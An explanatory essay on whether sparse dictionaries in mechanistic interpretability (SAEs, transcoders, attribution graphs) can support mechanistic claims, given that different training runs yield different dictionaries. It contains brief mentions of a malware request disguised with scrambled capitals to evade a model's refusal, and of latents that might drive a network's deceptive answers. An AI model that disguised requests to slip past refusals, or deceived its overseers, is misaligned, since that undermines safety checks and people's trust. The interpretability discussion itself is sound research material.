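# Whether non-unique sparse dictionaries undermine claims to have recovered a neural network's algorithm

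## What does a sparse dictionary do, and what would it mean to recover an algorithm?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by breaking it into parts a person can understand. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions in the space of the network's internal states. A weighted sum of just a few directions approximates any one state, and there are usually more directions than the space has dimensions. Researchers label the directions, trace how they influence one another, and present the result as an account of what the network does. But training the dictionary again from a different random seed yields a different dictionary that approximates the states about as well. An explanation built on the first dictionary may therefore describe that dictionary and not the network. Whether it does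 depends on how researchers get from the dictionary to the explanation, and on how strong its claims are.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token is represented by a list of numbers called its activation. An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which copies information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

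Each number in an activation comes from one neuron, and a neuron usually doesn't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it.

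The working assumption behind this move comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Each feature, meaning a property that the network itself represents or uses, has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Elhage and colleagues conceded that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature, but they thought that features come in natural units, so that "cat" and "car" are two features while "cat plus car" is only a mixture. A dictionary that changes from run to run puts that intuition in doubt.

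Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training small networks to pass five features through two dimensions and varying how often each feature was present. When features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up neighbouring features, but rare features seldom occur together and so interfere little.

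*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a still smaller case, in which a single number stores two features, +1 for the first and −1 for the second. When only one feature is present, the sign identifies it. When both are present, they cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, both occur together with probability *p*², which is tiny for rare features. The activation alone does not determine which features produced it. Every method described below settles this by assuming that few features are active at once.

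### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary from a large sample of activations, with no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

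$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. One column, together with the encoder rule that sets its coefficient, makes up a latent. (Many papers call this a feature, which assumes the answer to the question of whether the latent matches anything in the network.) In the original recipe, training minimises

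$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The loss does not depend on what the rest of the network does with $x$. Bricken and colleagues noted this as an advantage, because it meant they could use a latent's downstream effects as a later check.

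The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, but the L1 penalty used with it also makes the surviving coefficients smaller than they should be. TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each activation and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active rather than how large their values are. Suppose four latents receive −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 2.0. ReLU keeps the last three, TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the 2.0, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the 0.6 and the 2.0.

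The researcher also chooses how many latents the dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer. Later dictionaries were far larger. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. These figures are the sizes of fitted dictionaries, not counts of the features in either model.

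The distinction was easy to lose sight of because the early ambition was to list every feature. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues hoped for a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", a phrase that Paulo and Belrose (2025) quote as the field's starting hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Such a list appealed for safety reasons, since it might let researchers check that a network contains no machinery for lying, which no amount of testing on examples can establish. A year later Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, though they thought that finding similar latents in different models was evidence that models are really composed of features. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries that differed only in their seed and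 concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list.

### From latents to circuits

A dictionary is a list of parts. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the parts affect one another. A circuit is a set of parts and their connections, proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

SAEs make the connections between latents in different layers hard to compute, because there is usually an MLP between them whose response to a change in the earlier latent depends on everything else in the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this latent activates a later one, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether Polish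 surnames sometimes fail to.

Their remedy was the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE and differs only in its training target. An SAE reads an activation and reproduces that activation; a transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's *output*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

With transcoders standing in for the MLPs, the direct contribution of latent *i* to a later latent *j* at the same token becomes a simple product:

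$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier latent and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of the later one. Only the coefficient $z_i$ changes with the input, so the dot product describes a connection that holds for all inputs, at least within the transcoders. Whether the same connection exists in the original MLP depends on how well the transcoder imitates that MLP.

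Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, scaled this up into a procedure for explaining single answers. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Swapping these in for all of a network's MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test network, the largest version had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and its top prediction for the next token agreed with the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy cases were out.)

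Half is too low for explaining any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They measure the transcoders' error at each layer and token, add it back in as an error term, and hold the attention patterns (the weights that set which earlier tokens each token draws on) at their values from the original run. The local replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models work alike.

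The attribution graph depicts this local model. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Its edges are direct effects of the kind given by the product above, including those that pass through the fixed attention patterns. For example, the 18-layer network completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed latents that promote the word's first letter in its proper position. These feed latents for saying "DAG", which raise the probability of that output. Other latents indicate that the text is inside an acronym.

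The full graph is much messier than that. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes the weakest, typically removing nine in ten nodes, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group the remaining nodes by hand. For example, three latents were active on "Digital", each for a different case or context of the word, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered. The readable diagram therefore depends on the dictionary, the pruning rule and human judgement.

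The graph also has gaps. Error terms feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the explanation stops wherever one matters. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and researchers could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model attends where it does. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", a model will supply "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the main step, which is that the model looked back there because "Aunt" had come just before it. Inactive latents are missing too, unless the researcher adds them. They matter for questions such as why a model invents facts, where the cause may be that a "can't answer" latent was suppressed.

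### Three strengths of claim

A finished circuit can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the latents describe the activations, meaning that their sums come close to the real activations and that one can put into words when each latent is active. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that if the latents are intelligible and account for the activations, they are a valid way to understand what the activations contain, even if they turn out to be poorly suited to describing the computation.

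A predictive claim is stronger, because it means that running the circuit in place of the network would produce the same answers. Ameisen and colleagues' 50% figure measures this kind of agreement.

The strongest claim, the mechanistic one, is that the network itself takes the steps shown in the circuit, with the same intermediate results feeding into one another in the same way. Recovering the network's algorithm means establishing this claim. For example, a child adds 36 and 59 by adding the units and carrying the one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found what looks like a different method, in which one path looks up that 6 and 9 give a final 5, others estimate the rough size of the sum, and the results combine to give 95. Both methods give the right answer, so a circuit that only predicts answers could depict either, but at most one describes what the model did. Interventions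 on the network's internals can help decide between such accounts, so Shi and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for accounts that predict the effects of interventions they were not fitted to.

A transcoder can satisfy the predictive claim but fail the mechanistic one, as Olah demonstrates with a network that only computes absolute values. For each input number the network computes $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and a transcoder trained on varied data learns almost exactly those terms. Olah then made one data point, with ones in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new latent that recognised this point and produced the whole output for it, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three. The network itself has no mechanism specific to that point. This toy case is enough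 to prove that such a mismatch can happen, but Olah calls his note very preliminary, and it leaves open how often this happens in real language models.

He also gives a reason to expect the damage to be limited. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different routes, but if they must also agree on the contents of memory after every operation, they are probably the same algorithm. Transcoders face a similar constraint because they have to match the network's state layer by layer. Cross-layer transcoders can more easily depart from the network's algorithm, because a latent that reads from an early layer can write directly to much later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this failure in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones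 and still matched the model's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had found a possible example in a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each strengthening the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen chain into latents at the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement no longer appeared. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the network really does build up its answer through that mutual reinforcement, the graph misrepresents how the network works.

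## Why would having many good dictionaries be a problem?

A circuit can misrepresent a network even if a researcher trains only one dictionary. Having many good dictionaries adds a further difficulty. A researcher who happened to train a different one would have drawn a different circuit, and might have no grounds for trusting either over the other. Stated step by step, the argument is:

1. Many different dictionaries reconstruct a network's activations about equally well.
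2. Circuits built from these dictionaries differ in substance, in their parts or in how the parts connect.
3. The training objective gives no reason to treat one of the dictionaries as the network's own.
4. No other evidence in hand gives such a reason.
5. Therefore a circuit built from one dictionary reports, at least in part, the choice of that dictionary, and does not show that the network takes the steps in the circuit.

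People usually leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. If some other test singled out one dictionary, it wouldn't matter that training had failed to do so. The conclusion applies only to the mechanistic claim, since many dictionaries can describe the same activations and many circuits can predict the same answers. A particular circuit might be right, but the researcher couldn't tell whether it was.

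Researchers who rely on causal tests deny premise 4, hoping that interventions on the network will support one circuit over another. Other researchers point out that some latents appear in nearly every training run. This weakens premise 1, because a circuit made only of such latents would be much the same whichever run it came from. One can also challenge premise 2 by accepting that circuits differ in detail but denying that the differences change the conclusions people draw from them. Finally, the argument assumes that two different circuits are competing accounts of the network, which is open to question.

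The same difficulty arises without dictionaries. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions that were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could often be interpreted in several ways. Language models are too large for a complete list, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So an explanation may be closer to unique on some inputs than on others.

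### Differences that don't matter

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. The order of the columns is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so swapping two latents changes only their labels. Scale is also arbitrary, because doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its coefficient leaves its contribution to the activation unchanged. If lengths were unconstrained, training could make the directions longer and the coefficients smaller, which would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual remedy is to fix every direction at length one, as Dorrell (2026) does in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*.

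Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, build these allowances into a definition. Take two SAEs of the same design and train them independently on unlimited data. The design is nearly identifiable if, after reordering the latents of one and flipping signs where necessary, the two have almost the same directions *and* assign almost the same coefficients to almost every activation. (Sign flips matter only for designs that allow negative coefficients.)

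This definition requires agreement between runs, which researchers can measure, and doesn't mention the network's true features, which they can't observe. Nelson and colleagues note that if runs disagree, the design doesn't reliably recover the truth. Agreement doesn't show that it does, because a design could return the same wrong dictionary every time. They also propose modified SAEs that are more stable and reconstruct better than standard TopK ones, so premise 1 describes current methods, not necessarily all methods. But a more stable method helps with the mechanistic claim only if the network uses the features it finds.

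### Two dictionaries for coloured shapes

A small example shows all the premises at work. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes with four directions, $r$ for red, $b$ for blue, $s$ for square and $t$ for triangle. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles. The data contain four activations:

$$r+s, \quad r+t, \quad b+s, \quad b+t$$

The next layer reads colour as $r \cdot x$, which is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and shape as $s \cdot x$, which is 1 for a square and 0 for a triangle.

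Dictionary A is $\{r, b, s, t\}$. Dictionary B has one latent for each whole object, equal to that object's sum above divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to give it length one. Both reconstruct all the data exactly. For a red square, A uses two latents, each with coefficient 1, and B uses one latent with coefficient $\sqrt{2}$.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
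| Sum of coefficients per input | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Edges to the two readouts | 2 | 4 |
| Ablation on $r+s$ | removing $r$ leaves colour 0, shape 1 | removing the red-square latent leaves colour 0, shape 0 |
| Squared error on $r$ alone | 0 | 1/3 |

The edges come from the dot product of each latent's direction with each readout. In A, red feeds the colour readout and square feeds the shape readout, while blue and triangle are at right angles to both readouts, so they feed neither. In B, the red-square latent feeds both readouts, the red-triangle latent feeds colour and the blue-square latent feeds shape. A researcher with A would report that the network handles colour and shape separately, while one with B would report that it recognises whole objects and looks up the properties of each.

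Ablation doesn't show which graph is right, because each correctly predicts the effect of removing its own latent. The effects differ only because the two researchers removed different latents.

An input outside the training data distinguishes the dictionaries. Given red with no shape, A reconstructs it exactly. B can only mix its red square and red triangle, and with nonnegative coefficients its closest reconstruction is $\tfrac{2}{3}r + \tfrac{1}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}t$. The colour readout falls from 1 to 2/3, and the shape readout rises from 0 to 1/3. But no such input occurs in training, so this error doesn't increase B's training loss. B's loss is lower than A's because B reconstructs the training data equally well with smaller coefficients.

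Now suppose we replace the next layer with a single unit that computes $\text{ReLU}((r+s)\cdot x - 1)$, which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. B now has a latent that tracks the unit exactly, and A has none. The network computes something different, but the SAE trains on the same activations as before, so it would return the same dictionary. This is the basis for premise 3.

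There is one more ambiguity, within B itself. The red-square and blue-triangle latents add up to the same activation as the red-triangle and blue-square latents:

$$(r+s) + (b+t) = (r+t) + (b+s)$$

If an activation contained all four directions, B could describe it in either way, with two active latents each time. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. The active latents are the nodes of an attribution graph, so even two researchers with the same dictionary could draw different graphs.

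### What the training objective rewards

The objective clearly ranks dictionary B higher in the coloured-shapes example. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, of the two terms in the loss, only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour, and that the sparsity term can reward a "red triangle" latent over separate latents for the colour and the shape.

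This happens in training. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) made synthetic data from four feature directions, combined in pairs like a colour and a shape. Their SAEs learned combinations instead of the separate directions. A reader commenting on their post doubted that any extra term in the loss would fix this, because someone could have generated the same data from a different set of directions. The reader hadn't worked the argument out formally, and also wondered whether missing the original directions was so bad.

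Dorrell derives more general conditions that the best dictionary for a given dataset must satisfy. One is that no latent may be active only when another one is. That rules out having both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent, since every labrador is a dog. Training can instead split "dog" into separate breeds, or keep a "dog" latent that doesn't activate for labradors. Researchers have observed both patterns in real SAEs. So a dictionary with no general "dog" latent is poor evidence that the network has no general representation of dogs.

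Making the dictionary larger doesn't remove this effect. As in Olah's toy network, using one latent that points straight at an activation incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using several that add up to it. So with enough latents, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint is always among the best. Dictionary B is a small example of this.

Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of latents from an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, there were no violations on the kind of web text used to train the SAE, but there were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code. The condition applies to an idealised version of dictionary learning, and a dictionary can satisfy it without being optimal. Still, the result suggests that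 real SAEs are close to optimal for their objective on their training data, and that the choice of data helps determine which latents exist.

A more hopeful line of work looks for settings that give better dictionaries. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with the wrong number of active latents per input learns incorrect features, and offers a way to find the right number. For the language model Gemma-2-2b, the number this method gave coincided with the best performance on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents predict a known property of the text. If this holds up, researchers can discard some dictionaries, leaving fewer equally good ones. In the paper's toy models, though, "correct" means matching the features that the experimenters put into the data, which doesn't show whether a later layer uses those features.

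### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this gap into a general objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which compactly describe the activations at a layer, from features of the model, which are the variables the model itself computes with. One way to look for features of the model is to find the decomposition that gives the whole network the simplest causal graph. They claim that methods which decompose one layer at a time will tend to find features of the activations rather than the features of the model that researchers want.

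Besides the coloured shapes, they give the example of a model that receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, although every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. The curve appears in the activations, and an SAE could represent it well by giving short segments their own latents. But no step of the model's computation uses the curve, so those latents would describe only the data.

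A computation can also create misleading structure. Suppose a small MLP with ten hidden neurons learns to output $x^2$. Its output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of hidden activations, and the nine directions at right angles to it are by-products. The hidden activations alone don't show which direction the output weights read, so an SAE trained on them will probably return a set of directions that doesn't include it. In a network this small, anyone could find the right direction by looking at the output weights. This would be much harder in a large layer that computes tens of thousands of overlapping functions, and the by-product directions might still look meaningful there, because each is active on inputs related to some real task.

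Transcoders, which most current circuit work uses, are only a partial remedy. A reader of the post gave the example of an MLP that only rotates its input. If the inputs lie on a curve, a transcoder would cut the curve into segments and predict each rotated segment from the original one. The resulting circuit would have many latents and edges for a single rotation. The Apollo researchers agreed, though they still thought transcoders were a step in the right direction because they draw on more than one layer.

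In the comments under the post, several readers objected that the examples didn't justify the title. They thought a layer's activations, which contain everything the model needs from that point on, were still a good place to start. The researchers accepted that they had no conclusive argument, which was why the title included "may be". They also rejected the idea that SAEs *always* find combinations. If there are two sets of nine features, with three active from each set at a time, separate latents need six active at once, while latents for pairs need nine, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate ones. But the model could still be using the pairs, in which case sparsity would favor the wrong latents.

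The objection I'd expect most working researchers to raise is practical.

One reader argued that it is valuable to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if an SAE supplies only "red square". The reader saw researchers as translating the model's internal language. Adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" should recover the effect of "red", so little is lost. This works in the coloured-shapes example. The researchers replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which represent the activations perfectly and, like the SAE's features, contain all the right information in the wrong arrangement. They said the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the model's variables from what later layers do. That seems right for mechanistic claims, but the reader's point stands for someone who only wants to know what information is present.

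Other readers proposed testing whether a latent belongs to the model by changing it and watching the output, which is the causal reply to premise 4. One sceptic asked how this test would distinguish the model's true feature from a latent that points in nearly the same direction.

Experiments on transformers with random weights also help test whether SAEs pick up structure from the data alone. Such a transformer has learned nothing, so any meaningful latents found in it must come from the text or the architecture. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from the two kinds of model get similar scores for how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active. An answer in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* accepts the result but relays a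 caveat from other researchers that the scoring procedure explains part of it. An informal comparison on the small model Pythia-70m did find a difference. With randomised weights, the most interesting latents responded to single tokens and most of the others had no obvious pattern, while the trained model's latents looked much better. Good scores therefore can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, but this doesn't mean that SAEs learn nothing about the model.

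### What if no single dictionary is right?

Lucius Bushnaq has described a case in which no single dictionary is the network's own. In his hypothetical example, a language model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space. The fifty dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal is a combination of them. Some circuits retrieve facts about elephants and read the elephant direction, while others work with size in general, for houses as well as animals, and read the size direction.

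The activation $a$ can be written in terms of animals, with directions $f_i$, or in terms of attributes, with directions $f'_j$:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

With a dictionary of animals, the circuits for facts about animals look simple, but a circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand latents. With a dictionary of attributes, the size circuit is simple, but every fact about elephants involves about fifty connections. Combining the two dictionaries doesn't help, because each sum already equals $a$ and together they give $2a$. Halving all the coefficients restores the right total, but then no coefficient equals the value the model's circuits read. A circuit that reads the elephant direction would appear to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from the attributes.

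Some readers objected that the attributes are the real units. If an elephant is only its attributes, the model has no separate concept of an elephant, and can't represent one with an arbitrary set of other attributes. Bushnaq accepted this limitation but thought it irrelevant, because some circuits respond to particular combinations of attributes, and a graph made only of attributes would hide those circuits. He also suggested a version with fifty extra dimensions, shared by all the animals, in which each animal has a random direction unrelated to its attributes. He expected the same problem there, though he hadn't checked this carefully.

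In an exchange over a similar example, a defender of SAEs pointed out that language models handle a huge number of tasks but need only a few at any one time. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so training may settle on fifty attributes because a thousand animals would take up latents needed for other tasks. This is a fair objection to the idea that SAEs must always learn the animals instead of the attributes. But the outcome then depends on the size of the dictionary and the rest of the training data, both of which the researcher chooses.

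Bushnaq's case is a thought experiment, and he says he is guessing that real models contain many like it. If he is right, premise 3 holds however well the loss is designed, because the network has no dictionary of its own for the loss to select.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope that a single dictionary could be complete rests on an assumption that Smith (2024) tried to make explicit in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Lewis Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and was giving his own views. The strong feature hypothesis is that every variable in a network's computation is a direction in its activations, and that each such direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both parts were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent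 *many* of their variables as directions, but he doubts the rest.

Smith's doubt is partly about what counts as one concept. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, and it isn't clear which a dictionary should contain. Adding more latents always allows finer distinctions, but these don't necessarily explain anything. Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats an operation needs a counter, and nobody could work out the counter's purpose from the texts on which its value is high. Smith holds that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small models, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within a grammatical circuit, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific.

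He also questions whether everything a system knows is represented somewhere in it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. Its preference is real and predictable, but the reason may not be recorded anywhere in the system. A network might likewise follow a rule through many small mechanisms, with no latent for the rule itself. Circuits would then come first, and would only sometimes produce features. Training a dictionary and then tracing connections between its latents assumes that features come first.

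If the strong hypothesis is false, different training runs have no complete list of features to converge on, so their disagreement is less surprising. Smith doesn't think this invalidates existing work on features. He thinks a lot depends on whether researchers want an example or a guarantee. A latent that demonstrably drives deceptive answers would be an important discovery even if it appeared in only one dictionary out of ten. Failing to find such a latent would be weak evidence of honesty, since another dictionary might contain one, and a network could deceive without a single direction that represents deception.

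## How much do equally good dictionaries differ?

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first have to decide which latents correspond. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

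### Changing only the seed

For their main comparison, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The cosine similarities clustered at high and low values, so most latents had either a clear counterpart or nothing close. On Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

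The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to their run however many runs were added, though nine runs are weak evidence for that extrapolation.

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each latent, then scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also scored well, so the unmatched latents weren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer,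 often non-English, words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the citation latent.

Overlap also depends on how the dictionaries are designed and trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found that over 90% of latents recurred.

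### Changing the number of latents

A researcher also has to choose a dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and asked whether the larger ones only refine what the smaller ones contain.

Their method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent is called novel because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and adding the latent counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they approximated the test by classing a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary.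 By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them all cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

The remaining latents had counterparts, so Leask and colleagues removed the counterparts when they added these latents. These swaps usually reduced the number of active latents. Some of the added latents resembled several old ones, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for blue and for square.

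To see how common such combinations were, they trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE's dictionary. It approximated each direction with about four of its own 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so a large dictionary partly recombines what a smaller one lists separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest has no such explanation yet.

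### Are the reconstructions equally good?

Dictionaries of different sizes are not equally good. In Leask and colleagues' series, the mean squared error of the reconstructions fell from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, while the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. Leask and colleagues also fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it still predicted text. The smallest dictionary recovered 88% of the performance lost when every activation is replaced by the average one, and the largest recovered 97%.

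Someone could therefore reject the small dictionaries for leaving too much out. That wouldn't settle which dictionary to use, because the error was still falling at the largest size and larger dictionaries contain more combinations. But the claim that dictionaries are *equally* good then has to rest on comparing those trained from different seeds rather than those of different sizes.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds are plausibly equally good, but the evidence is indirect. Paulo and Belrose don't report the reconstruction error of each run. Two runs of the same recipe on the same data probably end with similar errors, and their results don't suggest that the better-matched runs reconstruct better. Still, the 30% figure compares dictionaries that haven't been shown to be equally good.

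### Why the estimates range so widely

Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found matches for 94% of the latents. Differences in what each team trained and counted help explain why this figure is so much higher than 30%.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs from three seeds, varying the number of active latents (*k*) and the length of training. They called a latent stable if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the nearest decoder direction in each of the other two runs. Their matching was many-to-one, so several latents in one run could match the same latent in another.

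Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid a threshold altogether. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries with $n$ latents each:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(a_i,a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

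Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions, and $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing them. The absolute value makes a direction and its opposite count as the same.

| Study | Model and dictionary | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | same partner by encoder and decoder, cosine ≥ 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | same | 42% |
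| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, equal sizes | nearest decoder direction, cosine > 0.7 | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, *k* = 64, 12,288 latents | nearest decoder direction in both other runs, cosine ≥ 0.7 | 57% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, *k* = 64, 8,192 latents | same | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, *k* = 256, 8,192 latents | same | 3% |
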